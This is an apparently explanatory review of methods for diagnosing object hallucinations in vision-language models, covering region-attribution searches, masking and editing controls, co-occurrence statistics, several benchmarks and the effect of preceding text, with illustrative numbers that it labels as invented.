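EAZY can only remove the patches that attention points to. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, search for the regions by trial. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into 64 irregular regions of similar pixels and measures the word's probability with different combinations of regions visible. It keeps the preceding text fixed and needs no access to the model's attention or gradients. For a set of regions S, it computes:

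sufficiency(S) = p(word | only S visible, prompt, preceding text)

necessity(S) = 1 − p(word | everything except S visible, prompt, preceding text)

score(S) = sufficiency(S) + necessity(S)

Here is how three regions might score for a hallucinated "fork" (invented numbers):

| Region | Probability with only this region visible | Probability with only this region hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
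| Glare | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.20 |
| Plate | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 + 0.65 = 0.90 |
| Tablecloth | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 |

The necessity and sufficiency halves of the score each detect regions that the other misses. If two patches of glare are each enough to produce "fork", hiding one barely changes the word's probability, so only sufficiency detects them. If the model needs two regions together, neither is sufficient alone, but necessity detects both because hiding either one lowers the probability.

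There are too many subsets of 64 regions to test them all, so EAGLE uses a greedy search. It keeps the region with the best score, then tries each remaining region together with it, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has ranked all the regions. This requires scoring 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets. EAGLE took an average of 283 seconds to explain an object word from LLaVA-1.5-7B and 436 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A greedy search can also miss regions that matter only in combination, because it never revises an earlier choice.

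For object words in MSCOCO captions by LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE's highest-ranked point fell inside the object's bounding box in 80.5% of cases, against 66.2% for the best competing method. It fell inside the object's exact outline in 77.9%. This is good evidence that the search finds relevant regions, because the search doesn't use the boxes. EAGLE also did better on tests that add or remove regions in ranked order and track the word's probability, but this is weaker evidence because its search maximises nearly the same quantities.

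Some of the remaining fifth of cases are probably search errors. In others, the model may have relied mostly on something near the object, even though the object was in the image.

### The objection to comparing two runs

Chen, Guo and colleagues object to judging how much a word depends on the image by comparing only two runs, one with the full image and one without it. As EAGLE adds regions in ranked order, the word's probability may rise and then fall again, for example when the glare makes "fork" more likely and the tablecloth makes it less likely. The word can then have a similar probability in both runs, even though adding individual regions changed it a lot.

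The objection is sound. Their replacement, the influence score, uses the whole sequence:

influence = Σᵣ [p(word | first r regions) − lowest such probability]

A higher score is supposed to mean that the word depended more on the image. The supplement, however, describes a different calculation, which subtracts each probability from the highest one. With only four regions, the two versions can give opposite rankings:

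| Invented case | No regions | 1 region | 2 | 3 | 4 | Influence, main text | Influence, supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First region is enough | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Second region raises the word | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| Last region raises the word | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.40 |

The top row shows a problem with both. The sum starts with one visible region and leaves out the run with no image, so a word that a single region raises from 0.02 to 0.90 gets the same score as a word that is just as probable without the image. Real curves over 64 regions will rarely be so flat, but this case is a problem because a misread patch could produce the same pattern. It's safer to look at the whole curve, starting with no regions, than to rely on the score. Even the curve should be read with some caution, since an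 image with most regions missing is an unusual input and may itself cause fluctuations.

### Correcting wrong answers about objects

To study hallucinations, Chen, Guo and colleagues used yes/no questions with RePOPE's corrected labels. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, ranked the regions by their effect on the correct answer and removed the misleading ones until the answer changed. EAGLE's results relative to the strongest competing method were:

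| Model | Probability of the correct answer as regions are added | Regions that had to be removed | Errors corrected by removing at most 10% of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +65.4% | −82.3% | +106.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +164.7% | −73.1% | +109.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | +123.4% | −83.4% | +106.4% |

EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the next-best method within the 10% limit. This relative gain is more useful for choosing a method than for identifying causes, because it doesn't show how many hallucinations depend on a small part of the image. An increase of 106.6% could be from 10% to 21% of errors or from 40% to 83%.

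The errors also include objects that the model missed, which are not hallucinations. For example, InternVL3.5 failed to detect a spoon partly covered by a fork, but recognised it after EAGLE removed the head of the fork.

When a model wrongly answers "yes", removing image regions may make "no" more likely whatever the regions contain. EAGLE also searches for regions whose removal favours "no", so it will sometimes find a set that changes the answer by chance. Its advantage over other rankings suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation. It would help to know how often removing the same number of regions also changes a correct "yes" to "no".

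The individual cases are more informative. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in an image without one, and EAGLE traced the answer to a surfboard. The two boards look alike but usually appear in different settings, so visual confusion explains the error much better than co-occurrence does. In Qwen2.5-VL, a reflective area led to "cell phone" and a round pattern to "bicycle". The cause is less clear when the same model reported cups among children's plates and snacks. It may have mistaken something on the table for a cup, or the plates may have made "cup" more likely.

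### Controls for the removal itself

Zeroing tokens or covering patches disturbs the model, and part of the effect may be unrelated to their content. For errors about relations between objects, *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) reports that random changes to visual tokens modestly improved the model's score, although targeted changes of the same size improved it more. A removal test therefore needs a comparison with removing random patches. Che and colleagues compared different replacements for the most attended tokens but report no test with the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

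The random patches should form a block of the same shape and area as the removed region, placed elsewhere in the image. Five neighbouring patches can hide a whole small object, while five scattered ones hide only a little of several objects. Removing the patches that received the most attention for another word in the caption is also a useful comparison, because highly attended patches may matter to the whole caption.

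The replacement needs checking too. On Hall-COCO, Che and colleagues got these results with five tokens per word:

| Replacement for each token | Hallucinated objects removed |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 74.17% |
| Average of all visual tokens in the image | 66.67% |
| A randomly chosen visual token from the image | 63.33% |
| A neighbouring visual token | 61.25% |

Replacing the image tokens with neighbouring ones instead of zeros still removed 61% of the hallucinated objects, so the effect doesn't depend on zeros. This is surprising because a neighbouring token often shows more of the same thing, such as another part of the papaya. Either the exact patch mattered a great deal, or many of the words disappeared only because the caption changed.

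The zeros themselves may also disrupt the model. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) tested this on latent tokens, internal vectors that some models generate as intermediate steps before an answer. Values close to zero made one version of a model repeat itself, whereas random noise with the same mean and spread hardly changed the answers. These weren't visual tokens, so the result only suggests that zeroing visual tokens could cause similar problems.

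*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) tested four ways of replacing visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5. On one benchmark, its method for reducing hallucinations scored 3.55 with zeros, 3.48 with a vector trained to represent a missing image, 3.22 with shuffled tokens and 3.15 with noise. These scores show which replacement works best in that method, but that isn't necessarily the most neutral one, so a diagnosis should use at least two replacements.

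Another choice is whether to remove a patch before or after the image encoder, which spreads information between patches. Blanking the patch in the image keeps its content from reaching other tokens, while zeroing its visual token leaves whatever has already spread. In EAZY the difference was small, with hallucinated objects in 39.0% of captions after blanking the image patches and 38.8% after zeroing the visual tokens. The researchers infer that the bias comes from the image itself and not from the encoder. But blanking a patch also prevents any mistake the encoder would have made with it, so the comparison can't show where the mistake occurs.

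Suppose "fork" has a probability of 0.40 with the full image and a fixed text. A convincing result might look like this (again with invented numbers):

| Removed | Probability of "fork" | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens at the napkin's edge, replaced with zeros | 0.08 | −1.61 |
| The same tokens, replaced with the image's average token | 0.12 | −1.20 |
| A block of the same shape elsewhere | 0.35 | −0.13 |
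| The five most attended tokens for a real "dog" | 0.33 | −0.19 |

The napkin matters much more than the other regions, whichever replacement is used. If the random block had lowered the probability to 0.10, the napkin's effect would be very weak evidence that the word depends on the napkin.

### Misread baseball or missing companion

Even when a removal test passes all these controls, its result can be explained in two ways. In an example from EAZY, the model attended to a baseball when it hallucinated a baseball glove. If masking the baseball makes "glove" disappear, the model may have misread the ball as a glove, perhaps because of the leather and stitching. Or it may have recognised the ball and added a glove because the two usually appear together. In either case, masking the ball would remove the word and masking a random patch would not.

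The surfboard was an easier case because surfboards resemble snowboards and rarely appear with them. A baseball looks little like a glove and often appears with one, so co-occurrence is the more likely cause of a hallucinated glove, but this is a judgement about the objects, not a result of the test. If the model also names the baseball, it probably hasn't mistaken the whole ball for a glove, though it might still confuse a few of the ball's patches with one. For pairs such as a fork and a spoon, which look alike and also appear together, this reasoning gives no clear answer.

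Masking removes both the baseball's appearance and its identity. Telling the two explanations apart requires an edit that changes one of these properties and keeps the other.

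## Testing for objects and scenes that usually appear together

Replacing the baseball with a bat would remove what looks like a ball but keep an object that often appears with gloves. If the model still hallucinated "glove", co-occurrence would be the better explanation. To plan an edit like this, a diagnostician needs to know which objects usually appear together, and the simplest way to find out is to count how often they do.

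### Counting pairs of objects

Suppose that of 10,000 training captions, 2,000 mention a table, 500 mention a fork and 400 mention both (invented numbers). Then:

P(fork) = 500 / 10,000 = 0.05

P(fork | table) = 400 / 2,000 = 0.2

lift = P(fork | table) / P(fork) = 0.2 / 0.05 = 4

A fork is four times as common in captions with a table as in captions overall, so the lift is 4. A lift of 1 would mean that a table makes a fork neither more nor less likely. Lift is the same in both directions, but conditional probability isn't. P(table | fork) is 400/500, or 0.8, while P(fork | table) is 0.2. For a hallucinated fork beside a real table, the relevant figure is P(fork | table), and four out of five table captions mention no fork.

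The pairing may not even be between the fork and the table. The same totals could come from these captions:

| Captions (invented) | Number | Mention a fork |
|---|---|---|
| Meal, with a table | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| Meal, no table | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| No meal, with a table | 1,200 | 0 |
| No meal, no table | 7,800 | 0 |

Half of the meal captions mention a fork, whether or not they mention a table. The lift of 4 arises only because tables and forks both appear with meals. A model that had learned these statistics would write "fork" because it recognised a meal, and removing the table from the image would have little effect as long as the food stayed visible.

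A count also describes the whole training set, not the particular use of a word being investigated. The lift is 4 for every photograph with a table, including those where the model correctly names a fork or never mentions one.

In their 2023 study, Zhou and colleagues built an early score for co-occurrence in the captions of vision-language models. With n for the number of descriptions that mention an object, the score of a caption is

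CoScore = Σ (hallucinated objects i) Σ (other objects j) n(i and j) / [n(i) + n(j)]

For the fork and the table, the term is 400 / 2,500, or 0.16. Unlike lift, this term doesn't correct for how common each object is. If 5,000 captions mention a person, and mentions of people and tables are unrelated, about 1,000 captions will mention both by chance. The term is then 1,000 / 7,000, or 0.14, almost as high as for the fork, although the lift is only 1.

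The researchers applied the score to MiniGPT-4's descriptions of 5,000 MSCOCO images and found that descriptions with hallucinations tended to score higher. But the formula adds up terms only for hallucinated objects, so a description with no hallucinations scores zero by definition. The score also rises with every additional object in the description. The comparison therefore can't show that co-occurrence caused the errors. The study's theorem, which links less co-occurrence in training to fewer errors, doesn't show this either, because the formula in its proof gives a lower error as the pairing becomes more common.

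### Three routes from a pairing to a word

If the model did learn to associate forks with tables, the association could produce the word "fork" in three ways:

- **Through the image encoder's features.** The encoder may have learned features that suggest a fork whenever it processes a table set for a meal, so the visual tokens are already misleading when the language model receives them.
- **Through the language model's response to a visible companion.** The visual tokens represent the table correctly, and the language model raises the probability of "fork" in response.
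- **Through a default.** The model tends to write "fork" at that point in a description whatever this image shows.

Different tests reach these routes:

| Route | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's features | Train a classifier to detect forks from the encoder's output, then run it on fork-free images with and without the table | More false detections when the table is visible |
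| Response to a visible companion | Replace the table and keep the text fixed | "Fork" becomes less likely, while the classifier's output hardly changes |
| Default | Use an unrelated image with the same fixed text | "Fork" stays likely |

Replacing the table without checking the encoder combines the effects of the first two routes. These tests give the clearest results on captions where the model hasn't named the companion before the suspect word, because editing the image doesn't change the preceding text.

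### Replacing the companion and keeping the suspected region

Suppose the model may have mistaken a napkin's edge for a fork, or may have added a fork because of the table. The test replaces the table with something of similar size that rarely appears with forks, such as a bed, and leaves the napkin exactly as it was. It then repeats the run with the napkin's edge smoothed and the table intact, and once more with both changes. Here are two possible sets of results, again with invented probabilities for "fork":

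| Image | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Table replaced, napkin intact | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Napkin smoothed, table intact | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Both changed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

In the first case only the table matters, which fits co-occurrence. In the second, "fork" depends on both the table and the napkin. The table may have led the model to interpret an ambiguous edge as a fork, so the error involves both co-occurrence and misreading. Replacing only the table would give 0.08 in both cases and so wouldn't distinguish them.

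If neither change has much effect, the scene may be responsible. If so, moving the napkin and the table to a garage would lower the probability, as would removing the food in the meal-caption example.

### What happened when researchers removed companions

Huang, Li and colleagues tried several interventions of this kind in *Who Brings the Frisbee* (2024). The title refers to a photograph of a boy running across a green field. The model InstructBLIP wrongly described him as holding a frisbee. The researchers first counted the real objects that appeared in the same captions as hallucinated ones, using AMBER, a set of images with human labels for both real and commonly hallucinated objects. The five most frequent for InstructBLIP were tree, water, sky, beach and road. These are mostly words for scenery, but they are also common words, and the published counts don't correct for how common each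 word is.

The researchers then changed the image, the prompt or the model's internal vectors:

- They removed the object that their counts most strongly linked to hallucinations, and filled the gap with generated background (inpainting).
- They pasted a small picture of a rabbit into the top left corner.
- They asked the model to describe the foreground first and then the background.
- They looked for saliency inside the network, meaning vector dimensions whose values differed significantly between captions with and without hallucinations. They moved those dimensions towards their average in similar captions without hallucinations.

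The CHAIR scores, counted per object, were:

| Intervention | InstructBLIP, AMBER | InstructBLIP, MSCOCO | mPLUG-Owl2, AMBER | mPLUG-Owl2, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 16.1% | 9.0% | 17.5% |
| Companion removed | 11.7% | 15.0% | 12.9% | 19.6% |
| Rabbit pasted | 5.5% | 12.3% | 6.4% | 16.3% |
| Foreground, then background | 5.6% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Internal vectors changed | 8.1% | 14.9% | 8.6% | 15.7% |

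The most direct test of co-occurrence is to remove the companion object from the image. This raised the hallucination rate in three of four comparisons, which Huang and colleagues attribute to leftover background and editing artefacts. Part of the rise could come from how the rate is calculated, because removing a real object leaves fewer to mention. But that can't explain why the share of InstructBLIP's AMBER captions with any hallucination also rose, from 38.8% to 46.2%.

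These results don't refute the co-occurrence explanation. The model wrote new captions, and the averages cover all hallucinated objects, most of which may have been unrelated to the one removed. Removing the boy from the field, for example, would leave the grass, which might be just as likely to lead the model to mention a frisbee.

Comparing different pasted objects is more informative. With mPLUG-Owl2 on MSCOCO, the hallucination rate was 19.0% when the researchers blended in an object related to the scene and 14.5% when they blended in an unrelated one, such as a bird in a kitchen. Both edits disturb the image in a similar way, so artefacts are a less likely explanation for the difference. The difference fits the idea that a related object leads the model to mention other objects associated with it. However, an out-of-place bird may also take up more of the caption. Recall rose from 76.1%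 to 96.6% when the researchers pasted an unrelated object without blending it in. One extra object would not normally raise recall that much, so the scoring may have differed between conditions.

The two-part prompt reduced hallucinations the most, but it also changed the order and content of the captions. With this prompt, the model still described a frisbee in the frisbee photograph, whereas pasting the rabbit removed the frisbee from the description. Changing the internal vectors had smaller effects. The researchers chose the dimensions for their link to hallucination in general, so this test provides little evidence about co-occurrence.

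The study formally measures causal effect as the share of images with fewer hallucinations after an intervention. This ignores images where hallucinations increased, so even an edit that merely reshuffled the caption would seem to have a positive effect.

### Replacing an object with an unlikely one

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, keep one object in the image and replace another with something that rarely appears beside it. They justify the design with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The image X and the question Q affect the answer Y, and the co-occurrence bias C affects both the image and the answer:

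X → Y, Q → Y, C → X, C → Y

The path from X back to C and on to Y is a backdoor path, which links the image and the answer without the image causing the answer. Replacing an object is supposed to break this link. The graph makes sense for training, where familiar pairings shape both the images and what the model learns. After training, however, the model's answer depends only on the image and the question, so a learned pairing can influence the answer only through something visible or as a default. Replacing one object changes the part of this influence that depends on that object but leaves the default in place.

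The researchers edited 757 MSCOCO images to produce 1,387 new ones and asked yes/no questions about them. They defined three measures:

- CAC is the fall in accuracy, after the edit, for another object that is still in the image.
- AAC is the rise in accuracy for absent objects that often accompany the replaced one.
- CHR is the share of newly inserted objects that the model says are absent.

AAC is the one that matters for hallucinated objects. CAC and CHR count objects that the model missed, even though CHR stands for "counterfactual object hallucination rate". The accuracies give the rate of false "yes" answers about absent objects before and after the edit:

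| Model | False "yes", original | False "yes", edited | Reduction | Fall in accuracy on a present object (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 41% | 5.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 26% | 2.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 21.9% | 19.1% | 13% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 17% | 3.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 6% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 2% | 8.1 |

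In the other three models, the rate of false "yes" answers fell by half a percentage point or less, at most about 14 of the 2,774 questions. In every model, most of the false "yes" answers remained when the companion was absent. Some may come from the rest of the scene, some from a tendency to answer "yes" by default, and some from errors in MSCOCO's labels.

The last column shows that, after the edit, the models also answered "yes" less often about objects that were still there, which makes even the successes harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to co-occurrence too, because the edit removed something that usually appears with the remaining object. But damage from the edit, or a general shift towards answering "no", would produce the same drop. The results are clearest for Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5, where false "yes" answers fell by more points than correct ones.

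The paper suggests that newer models may be more prone to these errors, based largely on Qwen2.5-VL-7B missing 27.3% of the inserted objects. But that model also recognised only 70.0% of the objects present in the original images and had the fewest false "yes" answers, at 2.4%. It seems biased towards answering "no", which explains its missed objects without invoking co-occurrence.

### Removing the named object and keeping its scene

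The reverse edit removes the object but keeps the things that usually appear with it. If a model still names the missing object, *HII-DPO* (2026) calls this scene-conditioned hallucination. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the edit as a filter to find objects that a model can "detect" from context alone.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 MSCOCO images from the models' own training data, covered one object in each with a black rectangle, and asked the models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered yes for 51% of the images, LLaVA-NeXT-7B for 34% and InternVL2-8B for 36%. In the Qwen2-VL family, the rate rose with model size, from 6% for the 2B model to 22% for the 7B and 36% for the 72B.

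These rates are high, but the rectangle is a clue because it has the size and proportions of the missing object. If a rider seems to be sitting on a black box, the box probably hides a horse. A yes answer may therefore be a guess about what the box hides, which is a different error from reporting a horse in an empty field. LLaVA-1.5 did better on validation images that weren't in its training data, and the researchers conclude that it had learned biases from the training images. Memorization of specific training photographs could also contribute to the difference.

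To find out where the error arises, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal vectors, on ordinary images with and without dogs. They then tested the probes on 177 images with the dog blacked out. The probes' accuracy on the image vectors fell from 100% to 94.92% in deeper layers, while the model's own answers were right only 80.79% of the time. The researchers conclude that the vectors contained the right information and that the output layer introduced the bias.

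This slightly favors the language model over the encoder as the source. The dog was absent from all 177 test images, so a classifier that always answered "no dog" would have scored 100%. The probes also averaged over many positions, whereas the output layer uses only the last one, so the information could have been lost before it got there. A probe for dogs in dog-free images also doesn't test whether a visible leash or ball makes the encoder's features more dog-like. *NoLan*'s encoder test doesn't answer that question either.

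Retraining only the output layer raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the masked images from 49.0% to 84.2%. But the reported scores imply that its recall on the original images fell from 95.4% to 82.0%, so some of the improvement came from answering "no" more often. A change to the output layer can also compensate for an error that arose earlier in the network.

For a caption about a remote control, a bed and a person, Li, Zhou and colleagues also found higher logits for "TV" and "laptop" than for other absent objects. This could reflect co-occurrence with the remote, but a television is also likely in a bedroom. Only an edit that removed the remote and kept the bed could distinguish between these explanations.

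Newer models still make such errors, at least when the question encourages them. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, erased one member of a common pair from 1,595 images and asked 12 questions about each. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5% correctly and Qwen3.5-27B 48.0%. But many of the questions are leading. For example, one asks what the wheels under a skateboard are made of, when the wheels have been erased. A wrong answer may reflect the question's assumption that the wheels are there as much as the association between skateboards and wheels.

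### Strengthening the context in the prompt

Another way to test context is to keep the image fixed and change the prompt. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined this with a second test that keeps the prompt fixed and makes the object easier to see. They generated 124 scenes with an image model. Each scene contains an object that is unusual for that setting (A). They also made a second version of each scene with a typical object (B) removed.

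The first test has four levels of prompt, starting with a neutral question at Level 0. The next three levels add a claim that supports the wrong answer, introduced by "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". If errors increase while the image stays the same, the text has overridden the image. The second test pairs the neutral question about the unusual object with the full scene, a crop of the object and its surroundings (Cluster), or a crop of the object alone (Crop). If the model misses the object in the full scene but finds it in a crop, the error came from how it perceived the full scene.

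Two scores summarise the results, both in percent:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − average rate of missed objects in Cluster and Crop

PriorRobust = 100 − average of the two areas under the error curves

One curve shows the rate of missed A objects across the four levels, and the other shows the rate of false reports of B objects. If a curve's error rates are e₀ to e₃, the area under it is (e₀/2 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃/2) / 3.

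| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

InstructBLIP could find most of the unusual objects in the crops, but it gave wrong answers under almost any pressure from the prompt. In another experiment, *DO-Bench* tested four InternVL2.5 models on every combination of the four prompts and three views. The models missed more objects as the prompt's claim grew stronger, in every view, and closer views reduced the misses at every claim strength. The curves were roughly parallel for most of the models, which is good evidence that the two factors can be varied separately.

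However, PriorRobust combines a model's overall error rate and its sensitivity to the prompt in one score. A model with an error rate of 30% at every level would score 70, and so would one whose error rate rises from 0% to 20%, 40% and 60%, because both have an area of 30. Yet the prompt has no effect on the first model and a large effect on the second. The separate error rates for each level are more useful for diagnosis.

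A more basic limitation is that "I am certain" tests whether the model defers to the user's claim, and doesn't provide context that suggests a fork. The neutral question about the removed B object comes closest to testing co-occurrence, because only the scene makes the object likely. A test of co-occurrence through the prompt could compare "The photo shows a table set for dinner" with "The photo shows a wooden surface", without mentioning a fork in either.

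The crops also test only objects that are present in the image. For a hallucinated fork, the equivalent would be a crop of the napkin alone, which removes the table without inpainting. If "fork" stays likely, the model probably mistakes the napkin for a fork. If "fork" becomes unlikely, the surroundings mattered, although the crop also enlarges the napkin and may make it clearer.

### Artefacts from editing

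Inpainting can leave shadows, blurred edges or unintended objects. In *Causal-HalBench*, all seven models tested on captioning hallucinated more on the edited images than on the full set. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues removed companion objects, captions got worse in three of four comparisons. Co-occurrence may account for some of this, but unintended changes to the images are an alternative explanation in both studies.

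Xu and colleagues checked their edits with CLIP. The edited region's match with the old object's name fell from 26.5 to 22.4, while its match with the new object's name rose from 20.6 to 27.5. This suggests that the replacement usually looked right, but the check covered only the edited region and not the objects around it. *DO-Bench* estimated the strength of visible artefacts from changes in edges and lighting, and found no significant correlation between that strength and false reports of the removed objects in any of ten models. Crude artefacts are therefore an unlikely explanation for those errors. *DO-Bench* acknowledges that the measure can't detect an edit that looks clean but makes no sense in the scene. A smaller test with 50 real photographs showed the same general trends.

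For a single image, a useful control is to erase the table and paint a similar one back in. If "fork" still becomes much less likely, the editing itself caused the drop. Another control is to replace an unrelated object of about the same size. Trying two different substitutes for the table reduces the risk that one odd object skews the result. The pixels in the suspected region should stay identical, although its visual tokens may still change.

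### Whose co-occurrence?

Most of these studies choose companion objects using MSCOCO. This is reasonable for LLaVA-1.5, whose training data includes MSCOCO images, but its language model and image encoder were first trained on much larger datasets. Li, Zhou and colleagues note that Qwen2-VL was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A pair that is rare in MSCOCO may be common in these larger datasets, and vice versa. MSCOCO's object labels also leave out grass, trees and napkins. *ReactBench* takes its pairs from Visual Genome, which covers a much wider range of objects and relations but is still a substitute for the real training data. Zhou and colleagues considered counts from any single dataset biased, so they asked GPT-3.5 to suggest likely companions for training their correction model.

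A better guide is to count the model's own errors on images without a fork. Suppose it hallucinates a fork in 60 of 1,000 such images with a table (6%) and in 40 of 4,000 without one (1%). This sixfold difference is measured on the model's own output, so the test doesn't require knowing which captions the model learned from. The difference may still be due to the meals that often appear with tables, and it can't show why the model wrote "fork" for a particular photograph. But it is a reason to try replacing the table and checking whether the error persists.

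## Testing the text the model has already written

A model may write "fork" because its caption already contains the word "table". Replacing the table in the photograph while keeping the text fixed leaves that cause in place. The test is to edit the preceding text, keep the image and prompt the same, and measure the probability of "fork" again.

### Editing the preceding text

Suppose a photograph shows a plate of food on a table, without any cutlery. The model writes "A plate of food sits on a table with a knife beside it. There is also a fork". To find out whether "knife" led to "fork", a diagnostician records the probability of "fork" after four versions of the preceding text:

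1. The original text, cut just before "fork".
2. The same text without the suspect mention, "with a knife beside it".
3. The same text with neutral words in place of the suspect mention. They should be true of the image and have the same number of tokens, such as "with a wall behind it".
4. The original text with filler at the start, such as "This is an indoor photo."

The results might look like this (invented numbers):

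| Preceding text | Probability of "fork" | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | – |
| Suspect mention deleted | 0.10 | −1.44 |
| Suspect mention replaced with neutral text | 0.06 | −1.95 |
| Filler added | 0.40 | −0.05 |

The neutral replacement keeps the text the same length and "fork" in the same position, so the fall in the word's probability from 0.42 to 0.06 comes from the change in content. The filler makes the text longer, which would have raised the probability if length were responsible, but it changes almost nothing. Deletion alone couldn't have separated the effects of content and length, because it changes both.

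The replacement may itself lower the probability of "fork", since mentioning a wall can make "window" or "picture" more likely. Testing a second replacement, such as "in a brightly lit room", guards against this. The filler's position also matters, because filler at the start only adds length, while filler between "knife" and "fork" also separates the two words.

The test identifies only the immediate cause of a hallucinated word. The model may have written "knife" because it misread the edge of a napkin, in which case that misreading would also have indirectly caused "fork". "Knife" should therefore be diagnosed separately. If "fork" also occurs earlier in the caption, the first mention is the one to examine.

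### Length or context?

Hallucinations become more common towards the end of captions. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) found this in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, using 16,000 InstructBLIP captions in which people had marked the inaccurate passages.

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues suggest two reasons. Early errors may lead to later ones, which they call a snowball effect, or the model may follow a template from its training. LLaVA-1.5 tends to open with "This image features" and to start a later paragraph with "In addition to", which commits it to naming another object even if none are left. Their position data fit both explanations, as well as the simpler one that the model mentions small, hard-to-recognize objects last.

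In another experiment, LLaVA-1.5 described 500 images and then answered a separate yes/no question about whether each object it had named was there. It answered no in about 10% of cases, and object detectors tended to agree with those answers. The separate question leaves out the caption, so the caption's text may have produced some of the words the model later rejected. But the question also names the object and asks for a different kind of answer, and these differences could also have changed the model's response. The 10% is a share of all the objects named, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations depend on the preceding text.

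Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that length is not the cause in itself. In their view, a model tries to make its description coherent and complete, and invents objects when it runs out of ones it can recognise. They tested this on 500 MSCOCO images with three models, using the relative position of each hallucinated word:

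relative position = position of the word / length of the response

In one test, researchers cropped each image to about a third of its area. In another, they added two sentences about the image to the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. Hallucinations appeared earlier in both tests, and adding more sentences moved them earlier still.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a model hallucinates only after it has written a lot, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. A model that has to describe "other details" must skip the obvious objects and start with difficult ones, so poor image evidence would also produce early errors. The added sentences also lengthen the text between the image and the answer, so this test doesn't hold total length constant. Cropping avoids that problem, but it cuts off parts of objects and removes their surroundings. A hallucination's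 relative position can also change when only the caption's length does. For example, word 60 is at 0.75 in an 80-word caption and 0.50 in a 120-word one.

Zheng and colleagues also gave each image five different prompts and checked which hallucinated objects came back. They report that objects found in only one of the five responses made up about 30% on average, but their formula counts appearances, so an object that occurs in all five responses counts five times. This 30% of appearances corresponds to between 46% and 68% of distinct objects. Roughly half or more of the hallucinated objects therefore depended on the prompt or on the text that followed from it. The rest came back under different wording, which suggests that the cause was the image or a default of the model rather than one particular preceding sentence.

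Shortening captions reduces hallucinations whatever their cause. In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, Han, Cho and Hong (2026) kept the opening sentence of each caption and cut the caption at the first later sentence that the image did too little to support. This halved the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object, from 21.93% to 10.87%. CHAIRᵢ, the share of object mentions that are hallucinated, fell much less, from 7.07% to 5.77%, so a good part of the improvement came from naming fewer objects.

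### When one error leads to another

The clearest evidence that false text can cause errors comes from conversations. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 4,973 questions about photographs and had ChatGPT write a false description for each, which contradicted the correct answer. They placed the description in the conversation as if the model had written it, then asked the question with the image still available. They also tried an accurate description and an unrelated exchange that said nothing specific about the image. The accuracies were:

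| Earlier text in the conversation | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-v2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.24% | 62.12% | 75.17% |
| Accurate description | 89.28% | 75.39% | 93.20% |
| Unrelated exchange | 65.35% | 56.46% | 74.68% |
| False description | 14.96% | 21.40% | 2.63% |

Unrelated text serves as a control here, like the neutral replacement and the filler. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while a false description lowered it by 56. After reading the false description, LLaVA-1.5 switched to the false answer on 78% of the questions it had answered correctly when they were asked alone, compared with 23% for GPT-4V.

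ChatGPT's false descriptions might be more misleading than a model's own mistakes. A smaller test with GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 suggests that models' own mistakes also mislead them. It paired hallucinations from the models' own descriptions with questions that the models could answer correctly in isolation. More than 59% of the answers then repeated the earlier hallucination.

For captions, the main limitation is that each question is about the false statement itself. The experiments test whether a model that wrote "knife" will repeat the error by confirming that there is a knife, but not whether it will make a new one by adding "fork". The flip rate was close to 100% for imagined objects, but Zhong, Feng and colleagues note that this could reflect the models' tendency to answer yes.

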